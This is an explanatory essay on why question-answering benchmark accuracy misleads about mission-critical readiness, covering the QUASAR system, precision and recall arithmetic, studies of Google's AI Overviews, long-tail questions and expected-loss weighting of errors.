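# Why benchmark accuracy can mislead about whether a question-answering system is ready for mission-critical use

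## What does the argument say, and what do question-answering scores measure?

A question-answering system is software that takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. The doctoral thesis *Question Answering over Heterogeneous Sources* (Christmann, 2025) traces the idea back to Baseball, a program from 1961. Some current systems answer from what a language model retained in training, others first look things up in documents, tables or databases, and many do both. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, each with a reference answer that it counts as correct. The usual score is the share of questions on which a system's answer agrees with the reference.

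Christmann and Weikum argued at the end of their December 2024 technical paper, *RAG-based Question Answering over Heterogeneous Data and Text*, that a system with 80 or 90 percent precision and recall would still get too many questions wrong, or leave too many unanswered, for mission-critical work in business or science. They wanted their field to think beyond what they called a "benchmark mindset". To judge their argument, readers need to know something about how these systems arrive at an answer and what the percentages count.

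### How a system gets from question to answer

A large language model may answer from memory when asked who was the first Chinese player in the NBA, the North American basketball league. Memory works well for facts that thousands of web pages repeat, but badly for long-tail questions, which are about subjects that few sources mention. Christmann and Weikum expect a model to easily name the most valuable player of the 2024 NBA season, but to struggle with the same question about the German league.

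The common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system first searches for evidence and then has a language model write the answer from it. *Large Language Models, Knowledge Graphs and Search Engines* (Hogan, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which Weikum co-wrote, finds that RAG often improves answers but does not solve the problem of long-tail questions. The search sometimes misses relevant material or returns it in a form, such as an image or a table, that the model handles poorly.

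Christmann and Weikum built a RAG system called QUASAR, and the basketball question is one of their examples. QUASAR starts by using BART, a small language model with 140 million parameters, to rewrite the question as a short form. The form lists the expected answer type (a person, specifically a basketball player), the entities (China and the NBA) and the time cue ("first"). QUASAR then uses the form to guide its search.

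QUASAR searches Wikidata (a free database of facts about people, places and things) and the English Wikipedia, including its tables. A name like "China" may mean the country or a Chinese team in any of a dozen sports, so QUASAR keeps several interpretations and collects material for each. It turns every fact and every table row into a line of text. For example, a row from one player's career table becomes "Wang Zhizhi / NBA Career / Season: 2000-2001, Team: Dallas", followed by the number of games. This can produce many thousands of lines, so QUASAR keeps only the 1,000 ranked highest by BM25, a classic formula that scores a text by the words it shares with a query.

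A language model could read all 1,000 lines, but that would take a lot of computation and much of the material would mislead it, so QUASAR re-ranks the lines first. A graph neural network, a model that works on networks of linked items, connects each line to the entities (people and things) it mentions and scores lines and entities together. It keeps the top 100 lines, and a second pass keeps 30. On a set of development questions, QUASAR got 57.4 percent right with re-ranking and 46.8 percent when BM25 alone picked the 30 lines.

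Finally, Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, generates the answer, in this case Wang Zhizhi, from the form and the 30 lines. Christmann and Weikum had fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on the benchmarks' own practice questions.

The system can fail at any of these stages. The first model may misread the question, the search may miss the right table, the re-ranker may discard the right line, and the last model may pick the wrong name from good evidence. A benchmark score depends only on the final name.

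### What the percentages count

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a system answers correctly. If the system can also decline to answer (researchers call this abstention), accuracy alone no longer tells wrong answers from missing ones, and two further measures come in:

- precision = right answers ÷ all answers given
- recall = right answers ÷ all answerable questions

*Coverage* is the share of questions that the system chooses to answer at all.

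Suppose a test has 1,000 answerable questions, and a system scores 0.90 on precision and 0.80 on recall. A recall of 0.80 means the system answered 800 questions correctly. Those 800 make up 90 percent of the answers it gave, so it gave about 889 answers (800 ÷ 0.90). About 89 of those were wrong, and about 111 questions went unanswered.

The total of failures here, 200, follows from recall alone. Precision settles only how they divide. With recall still at 0.80, a system with precision 0.80 answers everything and gets 200 questions wrong, while a system with perfect precision makes no errors and leaves 200 questions open. To a user these are very different machines. (As long as each question takes one answer, recall can never exceed precision, since a system cannot give more answers than there are questions.)

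*Precision* is currently used to mean accuracy among answered questions, for instance in *CalibraRL* (2026), a method for training RAG systems to hallucinate less. Good systems now look much alike on that measure. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) compares three RAG products that were right 97 to 98 percent of the time when they answered. Judged by precision alone, Google's Gemini and CustomGPT.ai would seem nearly equal, but Gemini declined 0.2 percent of the questions and CustomGPT.ai declined 11.1 percent. Per 1,000 questions, Gemini would get about 30 wrong and leave 2 unanswered, while CustomGPT.ai would get about 22 wrong and leave 111 unanswered.

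Christmann and Weikum mainly report precision at 1 (P@1), the share of questions for which the system's top-ranked answer is correct. Other researchers call this Hits@1. If a system gives exactly one answer to every question, and every test question has an answer, then P@1, accuracy, precision and recall are equal. The standard version of QUASAR always gives one answer, so it gave a wrong answer to every question it did not get right. A variant can also answer "unknown".

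When the answer to a question is a list, precision is the share of the listed items that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct items that the system listed. Hogan and colleagues asked a chatbot with web search for European Fellows of the ACM, distinguished members of a society of computer scientists. It returned five names, all correct, and gave no more when they insisted on a complete list. The official list had 201, so recall was about 2.5 percent despite perfect precision. They also asked several language models which winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, were born in Latin America. One model named Manuel Blum, born in Venezuela, who is the only correct answer, and Silvio Micali, born in Italy. That answer had full recall but a precision of one half.

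P@1 hides incomplete answers. *TCC-RAG* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a hit as a question for which at least one correct answer is among the top predictions. By that rule, the chatbot that listed five of the 201 Fellows gets full marks. This matters little on most benchmarks, because most questions have a single answer. CompMix, one of the benchmarks used to test QUASAR, averages 1.02 answers per question. Some newer evaluations grade lists item by item. In *CMASS* (2026), for example, an AI judge extracts every item a system has committed to and compares the items with the reference list, under a strict and a relaxed standard.

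### What QUASAR scored

Christmann and Weikum tested QUASAR on three benchmarks. One was *CompMix*, which their own group had released (Christmann, Saha Roy and Weikum, 2023) because most earlier benchmarks assumed a single source of knowledge and so gave little opportunity to measure the benefit of combining sources. Crowdworkers wrote its 9,410 questions, 2,764 of which form the test set. The questions concern books, films, music, television series and football. A typical one is which actress had a leading part in both *Terms of Endearment* and *The Evening Star*.

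TimeQuestions has 3,237 test questions about facts that depend on time, such as which club Cristiano Ronaldo played for before Real Madrid. The third benchmark, CRAG, was then a new test for RAG systems. Christmann and Weikum used only 436 of its questions, leaving out those that need live data, and checked the answers by hand.

| System (P@1, 2024) | CompMix | TimeQuestions | CRAG, 436 questions |
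|---|---|---|---|
| QUASAR | 0.564 | 0.754 | 0.362 |
| GPT-4, from memory | 0.528 | 0.306 | 0.633 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, from memory | 0.431 | 0.178 | 0.385 |
| Strong earlier system | 0.565 | 0.571 | – |

QUASAR missed about 1,205 of 2,764 questions on CompMix, 796 of 3,237 on TimeQuestions and 278 of 436 on CRAG. No system in the comparison reached 80 percent on any benchmark. The 80 or 90 percent in the closing warning therefore referred to hypothetical systems, better than any that Christmann and Weikum had measured.

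The paper's main result is about model size, not how bad these scores are. QUASAR, with about 8 billion parameters, roughly matched or beat GPT-4, with an estimated 1,760 billion, on two of three benchmarks. On the third, CRAG, QUASAR did much worse than GPT-4 and answered about ten fewer questions correctly than the bare Llama model, which is the same small model without any search. Christmann and Weikum suspect that CRAG needs more of the web than Wikipedia and Wikidata. GPT-4 trails QUASAR by 45 points on one set of questions and leads it by 27 on another, so neither system has a general "accuracy" that a buyer could look up.

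*Answer presence* is the share of questions whose reference answer appears somewhere in the retrieved evidence. When Christmann and Weikum restricted QUASAR to tables, it answered 53.6 percent of TimeQuestions correctly, although answer presence in the top 100 pieces of evidence was only 34.7 percent. For at least 18.9 percent of the questions, the system gave a right answer that was not in that evidence and must have come from the model's memory or from patterns it picked up in fine-tuning. Christmann concedes in the thesis that the model could have ignored the search results. A benchmark gives full credit for a right answer from memory, but that answer is less useful to someone who wants to check it against its source.

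### What has happened on the same benchmarks since

These results are from 2024 and compare a small model with a GPT-4 that had no web access. Some scores have since risen and others have fallen.

On TimeQuestions, *Plan of Knowledge* (2025) reports 83.2 percent on the same number of test questions, with a system that splits each question into steps and retrieves dated facts for each. That score is within the range Christmann and Weikum had in mind, but Zhang and colleagues found that the training and test questions of TimeQuestions partly overlap, so a model fine-tuned on the training questions may have seen some of the answers. They therefore reran two rival systems with a language model that had not been fine-tuned for the task. One of them, TimeR4, scored 61.7 percent, compared with the 78.1 percent that *Plan of Knowledge* lists for it. Zhang and colleagues' own system scored 71.0 percent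 under the same condition.

QUASAR's 75.4 percent also comes from a model fine-tuned on the benchmark, so the same doubt applies. Nobody has shown how much of the score is due to leakage. Fine-tuning also teaches a model the expected answer format, and *Plan of Knowledge* attributes GPT-4o's lower score of 67.1 percent in the same pipeline to a format mismatch. Later systems don't necessarily score higher. *Temporal-Aware Heterogeneous Graph Reasoning with Multi-View Fusion for Temporal Question Answering* (2026) presents 53.9 percent on TimeQuestions as an advance over comparable methods.

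On CRAG, researchers now commonly sort answers into accurate, hallucinated (wrong) and missing. *KERAG* (2025) reports 73.2 percent accurate, 20.2 percent hallucinated and 6.6 percent missing. *PrismRAG* (2025) reports 62.1, 22.9 and 15.1 percent, respectively. Neither result is directly comparable with QUASAR's 36.2 percent, which comes from human grading of a hand-picked subset. *KERAG*, by contrast, uses a language model to grade answers.

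The three-way split makes it possible to calculate precision, the share of given answers that are right, which P@1 does not. In the same evaluation, GPT-4o without any tools answered 34.1 percent of the questions correctly and 9.0 percent wrongly, and did not answer the rest. Its precision was therefore 34.1 ÷ 43.1, or 79 percent. The precision of the KERAG system was 73.2 ÷ 93.4, or 78 percent. KERAG answers more than twice as many questions correctly, but an answer from it is no more likely to be right. It also gives more than twice as many wrong answers, because it answers more often. Whether that is progress depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The KERAG evaluation uses a score that subtracts the hallucinated share from the accurate share, so one wrong answer cancels one right one. A hospital or a bank might weigh wrong answers differently.

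A newer P@1 score for CompMix is hard to find. *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (2026) reuses several hundred CompMix questions, but to test whether software can translate them into database queries.

### The argument in five claims

The warning takes up one paragraph at the end of the QUASAR paper. Taken apart, it contains five claims:

1. Even at 80 or 90 percent precision and recall, a substantial share of questions would get a wrong answer or none.
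2. Chatbots may be able to live with these errors. For mission-critical applications in business or science they would be a "showstopper".
3. The gap is "a shortcoming of all methods".
4. The data alone do not explain it.
5. A smart person with open sources and no time limit should be able to answer practically all questions of the trivia type that the paper deals with.

Christmann and Weikum assert these claims without testing them. They signal this for the claims about methods and data, which they introduce with "We believe".

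The claim that errors remain follows almost directly from the scores. The passage does not define precision and recall, but its phrase "answered incorrectly or not at all" fits the definitions above, and in the 1,000-question example the two kinds of failure total 200. Only the word "substantial" is open to dispute, because whether a number of errors is substantial depends on what the answers are for.

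Christmann and Weikum neither define *mission-critical* nor give an example. A reasonable reading is use in which a wrong or missing answer can cause serious harm to an organisation, a person or a scientific result. For example, a company might ask its system for the last day on which it can cancel a warehouse lease. The system gives a date one month too late, and the company pays rent for another five years. Or a research team pooling the published trials of a drug might ask which of them reported liver damage. The system lists nine trials and omits two. Every trial listed is correct, so the team sees no sign of a mistake and underestimates the risk. P@1 would count the lease answer as one error and the list of trials as a success.

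The contrast with chatbots is less clear than the passage suggests, since the same chatbot can settle a bet about a film and answer a question about a dose of medicine. The difference lies more in how a system is used than in what kind of system it is. The QUASAR experiments also involve no users, no deployment and no estimate of the harm any error would do, so the claim that these errors would stop a serious application rests on the judgement of Christmann and Weikum, two experienced researchers. They may well be right, but their claim is about business and science, and their experiments used questions that they themselves call trivia.

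The claim about all methods is also broader than the evidence. The comparison covers three language models working from memory and a handful of systems that combine sources, all from 2024 or earlier. All of them fell well short of 80 percent, but this doesn't show that they fail on the same questions, which would matter to anyone hoping to use one system to catch another's errors.

The argument depends on the claim that a careful human reader could find the answers in open sources. If so, the information exists and the questions make sense, so the fault must lie with the method. This is how Christmann and Weikum conclude from the low scores that the methods fall short and that the data alone is not to blame. They offer some diagnosis of QUASAR, finding that its search failed to retrieve the reference answer for about a quarter of the CompMix questions. But in the paper they did not recheck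 the benchmarks' reference answers or have anyone try to answer the questions using a web browser.

CompMix lends the human claim a little support. According to Christmann, the crowdworkers who supplied the questions also recorded where they had found each answer, which was either Wikidata or the text, tables or infoboxes of Wikipedia. So for every question, at least one person who could consult sources found an answer. But that person had also helped to write the question and knew what it meant, and their answer became the reference against which other answers are graded. A fair trial would give the questions to people who had never seen them, let them take as long as they liked, and have someone else check both their answers and the reference.

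## How many wrong answers remain when nine in ten are right?

Suppose a company's staff ask 2,000 questions a week, and the system always gives an answer. At 90 percent accuracy they get about 200 wrong answers a week, at 99 percent about 20, and at 99.9 percent about 2. On average, N questions at accuracy p produce N(1 − p) errors. Two hundred errors a week is probably "substantial", to use Christmann and Weikum's word. How much harm the errors do depends on how many questions people ask, what they use the answers for and how badly a mistake affects them.

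### Volume: Google's AI Overviews

The best-known calculation of this kind concerns AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. At the request of The New York Times, a start-up called Oumi tested them with 4,326 Google searches built from SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of short factual questions. The newspaper's article, which also ran in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reported that they were 85 percent accurate in October 2025 and 91 percent accurate in February 2026, after Google had replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3. In one case, the Overview said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened in May 1986.

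*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes how Oumi's software typed each question into Google, took a screenshot of the Overview and collected the passages it linked to. OpenAI's GPT-5 compared the answer with the reference answer, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, checked whether the linked passages supported each statement. Oumi kept only the Overviews whose links all led to a passage it could find, so the 91 percent figure is based on 1,609 Overviews. The sampling error is small, at 1.5 percentage points either way, but the Overviews Oumi kept may be more or less accurate than those it excluded.

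Of the 1,609 Overviews, 137 gave a wrong answer, 842 gave the right answer but made at least one statement that the linked passages did not support, and 630 were both right and fully supported. So 57 percent of the correct answers included something a reader could not confirm from the links. The newspaper reported that this share rose from 37 to 56 percent between the two rounds. Webb gives the same percentages for the 158 questions that Oumi could assess in both rounds, but as shares of all 158 Overviews. As shares of the correct answers, they would be about 42 and 60 percent. The share rose by either measure, but the sample is small.

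The article then converts a 9 percent error rate into "tens of millions" of wrong answers an hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour according to Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year*. Nine percent of that is 51 million. This calculation assumes that every search produces an Overview and that Overviews fail as often on everyday searches as on SimpleQA.

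Estimates of the share of Google searches that produce an AI Overview depend heavily on which searches the researchers sampled. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending queries from the United States in March and April 2026 and received an Overview for 13.7 percent of them. Half of their queries were about sport, and three-quarters had three words or fewer. For queries phrased as questions, the share was 64.7 percent. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) cites estimates of 43 and 48 percent from the data firms Similarweb and Semrush. For searches by people looking to buy something, EMARKETER's *Post-purchase searches top Google AI Overview rates across the funnel* reports 86.7 percent.

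| Estimate | Share of searches with an Overview | Wrong answers an hour, if 9% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, trending queries | 13.7% | 7 million |
| Similarweb, all queries | 43% | 22 million |
| Semrush, all queries | 48% | 25 million |
| EMARKETER, commercial queries | 86.7% | 45 million |

Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, assumed that half of searches show an Overview and calculated 616 million errors a day, or 26 million an hour. The estimate of "tens of millions" of errors an hour still holds if at least a fifth of searches show one.

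The estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour may not hold for ordinary searches. Ortiz (2026) explains in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* that OpenAI's question writers had to find questions with a single undisputed answer that made GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* also notes that questions chosen because a model failed them will produce more failures. If Overviews appear on 43 percent of searches, the total falls below ten million an hour when the error rate on ordinary searches is under about 4 percent, and would be 5 million at 2 percent.

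Google replied that the study had "serious holes". A spokesperson objected that it used one AI to grade another, that SimpleQA is old and full of errors, and that the questions do not reflect what people search for. Webb answers that people at Oumi checked a sample of the AI verdicts by hand, though the one sample Webb describes had only 25 Overviews. Webb also responds to the concern about faulty reference answers, noting that Gemini models score within about 3 points of their SimpleQA results on Google's own corrected version. The objection about unrealistic questions is stronger, and Maarten Sap, a language-technology researcher whom Ortiz interviewed, called it "somewhat valid". It weakens the hourly total much more than the 91 percent, which remains a reasonable estimate for difficult factual questions. Google could settle the matter by publishing accuracy figures for real searches,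 but according to David Bader, a computer scientist whom Ortiz also quoted, it has published no comprehensive, independently verified ones.

The Decoder points out that Oumi did not test what users would have found without Overviews, and web pages contain mistakes too. N(1 − p) counts all the errors a system delivers, including those delivered to users who would have been misled anyway.

Two groups have tested Overviews since. Xu and colleagues broke 7,491 Overviews into 98,020 claims, compared each claim with the pages cited for it, and found that 11.0 percent lacked support. The cited pages contradicted 2.7 percent of the claims, disagreed with one another on 1.4 percent and did not address 7.0 percent. The study measured agreement with sources, which can be wrong, but it used queries that many people had typed. Some of the contradictions are small. For example, one Overview described the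 Artemis II spacecraft as orbiting the Moon, while its source described a single loop around it.

The newer test, from 16 to 18 September 2026, gives a worse picture. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark for which physicians listed what a good answer to each question should include and avoid. GPT-4.1 graded the answers. Where the list had the general item "no factually incorrect information", 93.4 percent of Overviews passed, close to Oumi's 91. But for 2,065 of the Overviews, the physicians had named a particular false or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2 percent of these made at least one such claim. The two checks covered different sets of questions, which may explain part of the gap. It cannot explain all of it, because the grader found more mistakes when it was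 told which ones to look for, and 28 percent of the Overviews that had passed the general check also made a claim the physicians had warned against.

HealthBench questions average 44 words, much longer than a typical search, but the main results held when Agnoli and colleagues kept only the shorter questions. They also tested the public version of HallOumi, which marked 54 of 100 sample statements as supported, while human readers marked 67. Oumi used a newer version, but if that version is also stricter than human readers, Oumi's figures for unsupported statements could be too high.

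High volume also exposes users to errors so rare that a benchmark would probably miss them. If a dangerous mistake occurs once in 100,000 answers, a test of 4,326 questions would have about a 4 percent chance of catching it even once. If 43 percent of Google searches show an Overview, users would see that mistake about 2,500 times an hour.

### Reports that rest on many answers

Many organisations combine answers, though few ask as many questions as Google's users do. An analyst assessing a company for a takeover might look up 20 facts, such as its debts, patents and contract end dates, and write a report that is sound only if all 20 are right. If each answer is right with probability p, and errors are independent (one wrong answer doesn't make another more or less likely), then all k answers in a report are right with probability p^k.

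| Accuracy of each answer | Flawless 20-answer reports, independent errors | Possible range if errors are not independent | Average errors per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 12% | 0 to 90% | 2 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 80 to 99% | 0.2 |
| 0.999 | 98% | 98 to 99.9% | 0.02 |

At 90 percent accuracy, a report that uses seven or more answers is more likely than not to contain an error. For 95 percent of 20-answer reports to have no errors, the system would have to answer correctly about 99.74 percent of the time.

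Independence is a strong assumption, so the table also shows the best and worst cases without it. In the best case, errors always occur together. At 90 percent accuracy, nine reports in ten would then be flawless and the tenth would be wrong in all 20 places. In the worst case, errors are spread evenly, two to a report, and no report is flawless. In general, the chance of a flawless report is at most p and at least 1 − k(1 − p), or zero if that is negative. For 20 answers, that chance is between 0 and 90 percent when accuracy is 90 percent, and between 98 and 99.9 percent when accuracy is 99.9 percent. A buyer therefore hardly needs to know how errors are distributed in the more accurate system, but this information is essential at 90 percent.

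In practice, errors seem to cluster somewhat. The Overviews that Xu and colleagues examined made about 13 claims each, and the cited pages supported 89 percent of the claims. If errors were independent, about 22 percent of Overviews would be fully supported, but 41.9 percent were. Some of the difference arises because Overviews vary in length and short ones are easier to get entirely right. Oumi's figures show a similar pattern. With about three claims per Overview and 67 percent of claims supported, 30 percent of Overviews would be fully supported if errors were independent, and at least 39 percent were.

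When errors cluster, more reports are flawless overall, but reports on some subjects can be much less reliable than the average suggests. Suppose half of the analyst's reports are about famous companies, where the system is right 98 percent of the time, and half are about obscure ones, where it is right 82 percent of the time. Average accuracy is still 90 percent, and the share of flawless reports rises from 12 to 34 percent. But nearly all the flawless reports are about famous companies. A report on an obscure company has only a 2 percent chance of being flawless, while an analyst who knows only the average accuracy would expect 12 percent.

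Later answers can also depend on earlier ones. If the system first has to identify the parent company and picks the wrong one, the next 19 answers may describe the wrong business. The chance of a flawless report is still p^k, provided that the system is right with probability p whenever all its earlier answers were right, but the flawed reports contain many more errors. If every answer after the first error is also wrong, a 20-answer report at 90 percent contains about 12 errors on average instead of 2.

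Checking the answers can undo much of this. If someone catches and corrects a share c of the errors, effective accuracy rises to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − c). Catching nine errors in ten turns 90 percent accuracy into 99 percent, and the share of flawless reports rises from 12 to 82 percent. Catching half the errors raises that share only to 36 percent. Both calculations assume that the check misses errors at random. A checker who consults the same mistaken web page as the system will miss the same errors, and may miss a whole cluster at once.

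Readers can check an AI Overview by following its links. Doing so would have exposed at least one error in Oumi's test, in which Google reported no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame but linked to the Hall's own list of members, which includes him. However, in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey that Chandler cites, users followed a link in the Overview on only 1 percent of visits. Good citations also don't help much in identifying which answers need checking. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well an Overview's sources supported its statements and how accurate it was by the physicians' criteria. Overviews with no citations scored about as well as the others.

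### Errors that cost different amounts

Accuracy gives every failure the same weight. To weigh failures by the damage they do, one multiplies how often each type of error occurs by what it costs, and adds up the results. This is the expected loss:

expected loss = (frequency of error type 1 × its cost) + (frequency of error type 2 × its cost) + …

Two of the products compared in *Why RAGs Hallucinate* show how the more accurate system can be the more expensive one. Gemini answered almost everything, while CustomGPT.ai made fewer mistakes but left about one question in nine unanswered. Imagine that a legal department uses them to look up contract deadlines. A wrong date costs it $1,000 on average, and an unanswered question costs $20, because a paralegal has to read the contract. (The costs are invented.)

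| Per 1,000 questions | Accuracy | Loss from wrong answers | Loss from missing answers | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 96.8% | 30 × $1,000 = $30,000 | 2 × $20 = $40 | $30,040 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.7% | 22 × $1,000 = $22,000 | 111 × $20 = $2,220 | $24,220 |

CustomGPT.ai is ten points less accurate but would save the department almost $6,000. Gemini becomes the cheaper choice when a wrong answer costs less than about 14 times as much as a missing one. At $100 for a wrong date, Gemini would cost the department $3,040 and CustomGPT.ai $4,420. The break-even point is rough because it depends on a difference of only eight wrong answers per thousand.

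Leaving out a right answer can cost more than including a wrong one. Suppose the research team looking for drug trials that reported liver damage has 100 to find. One system lists 80 of them and nothing else. Another lists 95, along with 60 irrelevant trials. Reading and rejecting an irrelevant trial costs the team $50 of someone's time, and the team estimates that missing a relevant one costs $5,000. The first system therefore costs $100,000 (20 missing trials) and the second $28,000 (5 missing trials and 60 irrelevant ones), so the second is the better choice even though its precision is only 61 percent. This holds only if someone checks the list, because irrelevant trials left in the analysis would distort it too.

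Agnoli and colleagues attribute 89 percent of the accuracy points that Overviews lost on health questions to missing content and 11 percent to false statements. On 413 questions that called for an emergency referral, Overviews sent people to care with the right urgency 94.9 percent of the time. The urgency was wrong in the other cases, about 21 in all, and one of those errors could matter more than hundreds of wrong museum dates. HealthBench partly accounts for this by giving its criteria different weights. An answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one.

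The formula is hard to fill in because the frequencies depend on what counts as an error. *One note in three* (2026) examined 565 notes by AI scribes, programs that listen to a medical consultation and write it up, and found that the share of notes with a flagged error went from 28 to 97 percent when only the review standard changed. It also cites a vendor that published a score of 90.2 percent but counted missing information as a defect only when it was major or critical. A hospital that multiplied the error rate from such a score by the cost of an average error would be combining numbers that refer to different sets of errors.

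The same error rate can also matter little to the company that runs a system and a great deal to the person who relies on it, until a court or a contract shifts the losses from one to the other. Google loses little when a user believes a wrong date, but in June 2026 a German court held the company liable for false answers in AI Overviews, as Bonk (2026) reported in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*.

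## Which questions do the systems get wrong?

A question-answering system rarely fails at the same rate on every kind of question. Its accuracy is a weighted mean, in which each kind counts in proportion to its share of the test:

accuracy = (share of kind 1 × accuracy on kind 1) + (share of kind 2 × accuracy on kind 2) + …

Suppose a system correctly answers 95 percent of questions about common subjects and 45 percent of questions about rare ones. If 90 percent of a benchmark's questions are about common subjects and 10 percent are about rare ones, the system scores 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90, or 90 percent. It would score 70 percent on a test with equal numbers of each, and someone who asks only about rare subjects would get correct answers 45 percent of the time.

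On a benchmark of 900 common questions and 100 rare ones, this system gets 45 of the common questions and 55 of the rare ones wrong, so more than half of its errors come from a tenth of the questions. Its developers still have little reason to work on the rare questions if they want a higher score. Raising accuracy on common questions from 95 to 98 percent adds 2.7 points to the overall score, while raising it on rare questions from 45 to 70 percent adds only 2.5.

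### Where QUASAR loses the answer

Christmann and Weikum measured how often the evidence still contained the reference answer at successive steps of their pipeline, QUASAR. On the CompMix test questions, the top 100 pieces of evidence contained it 75.9 percent of the time, and the top 30 contained it 72.4 percent of the time. QUASAR answered 56.4 percent of the questions correctly. Per 1,000 questions, then, the answer was missing from the top 100 for 241, and the last re-ranking lost it for another 35. The number answered correctly was 160 lower than the number with the answer in the top 30.

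Re-ranking loses few answers. On the development questions, the answer was in the original pool of 1,000 lines 76.0 percent of the time and in the final 30 lines 71.0 percent of the time, so most of the answers missing from the final 30 were never in the pool. As the language model received more lines, precision levelled off at 30 to 40 and eventually fell, because the extra material made the right answer harder for the model to identify.

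The gap of 160 is a net figure, because QUASAR also gets some answers right from memory. If it did so for 50 in every 1,000 CompMix questions, it must have missed 210 whose answer was in the lines it was given. The same problem affects the TimeQuestions figures. QUASAR answered 75.4 percent of those questions correctly, and the answer was in the 30 lines for 74.9 percent, but these may be different questions. The figures therefore don't establish Christmann and Weikum's claim that the answer-generating stage "hardly misses anything" there. Counting how often the answer is present can also make the search look better than it is, because a year or a country may appear in a line that has nothing to do with the question.

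### Obscure subjects

In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested how much information language models retain about famous and obscure subjects. They ranked films, books, scholars and other entities by popularity, using votes or views where they could. The "head" is the most popular entities, which together account for a third of all popularity. The "torso" accounts for the next third and the "tail" for the last. Popularity is so uneven that 99.9 percent of films fall in the tail.

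GPT-4 answered 40.3 percent of head questions correctly, 33.4 percent of torso questions and 19.0 percent of tail questions. On films, it fell from 59.3 percent in the head to 10.9 percent in the tail. Asked who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996, it named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel of the same title. The right answer was Stuart Woods. (Shared names can also make the questions in long-tail benchmarks ambiguous.)

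GPT-4's share of wrong answers fell from 23.3 percent for the best-known subjects (the head) to 15.9 percent for the most obscure (the tail). It fell because GPT-4 replied "unsure" more often, as Sun and colleagues had told it to do when in doubt. But when it did answer, it was right 63 percent of the time in the head and only 54 percent in the tail. Llama 2's share of wrong answers rose from 30.3 percent in the head to 38.6 percent in the tail.

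Those models are long out of date. The *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance's AI research team, Seed, gives scores for newer models on two relevant tests. SimpleQA Verified, the corrected version of SimpleQA, tests knowledge of obscure facts. *LPFQA* (2025), which Seed built with Peking University, has about 500 questions from professional forums in 20 fields, from law to aerospace. One question is how to write a tremolo between two whole notes more than an octave apart in an orchestral score. A language model turned screenshots of forum discussions into questions and answers, and experts then checked and corrected them.

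| Model (percent correct, without search) | SimpleQA Verified | LPFQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.1 | 51.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.6 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.8 | 54.4 |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 36.0 | 52.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.3 | 54.9 |

Gemini 3 Pro ranks first on obscure facts, by more than 20 points, but last on the professional questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rankings are the reverse. So "long-tail" covers at least two different weaknesses, and a buyer can't infer one from the other. Scores on professional questions have risen somewhat since November 2025, when GPT-5 scored highest of 12 models at 47.3 percent and the average was 39.1 percent.

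The differences between the columns matter more than the scores themselves. *LPFQA* added and removed questions according to how well models answered them, so the test's difficulty was partly a choice. ByteDance built the test and one of the models in the table. All five models are older than today's best, and a system with web access could look up many of these answers. Web search is less help with a company's internal records, which may not appear on the public web at all.

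### Questions that draw on many documents

Search helps most when one good page contains the answer. The 1,315 questions in *MONACO* (Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) usually need many pages. Crowdworkers wrote them by imagining what a history professor or an amateur chef might want to know, and others then broke the questions into steps and answered each step from Wikipedia. A question needs 43 pages on average, although the median is 12. The question of whether women are more likely to lead left-wing than right-wing parties in European countries needs 719.

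The best of 15 models, OpenAI's o3, reached an F1 score of 61.2 percent and answered 38.7 percent of the questions perfectly. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are. All 15 models had lower recall than precision; o3's recall was 59.5 percent and its precision was 68.1 percent. In a separate test on lists, GPT-4o's precision stayed between 75 and 80 percent, but its recall fell sharply as the correct list got longer.

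These models answered from memory. To test reading separately from searching, Wolfson and colleagues also gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B all the right pages. This raised F1 by about 10 points, but only to 58.7 percent at best. When the two models instead received the top 20 results of a BM25 search, they scored more than 12 points lower than with no documents. Poor search results can therefore be worse than none. QUASAR's result on CRAG, slightly below that of the Llama model alone, also suggests this.

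The *MoNaCo* experiments used models from 2025 and at most one round of search. Wolfson and colleagues note that they tested no "deep research" systems, which search repeatedly as they work. The experiments therefore can't support the claim on the University of Pennsylvania's July 2026 *MoNaCo* page that reasoning over large document collections "remains an open challenge for current AI agents".

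How much a missing item matters depends on the type of question. A list of 19 out of 20 suppliers is still useful, but a total that leaves out one of 20 invoices is wrong, and a reader can't tell this from the number. The answer to "Which is the largest?" is still right unless the missing item is the largest. A system will wrongly answer yes to "Do all the contracts allow early cancellation?" if it misses the only contract that doesn't.

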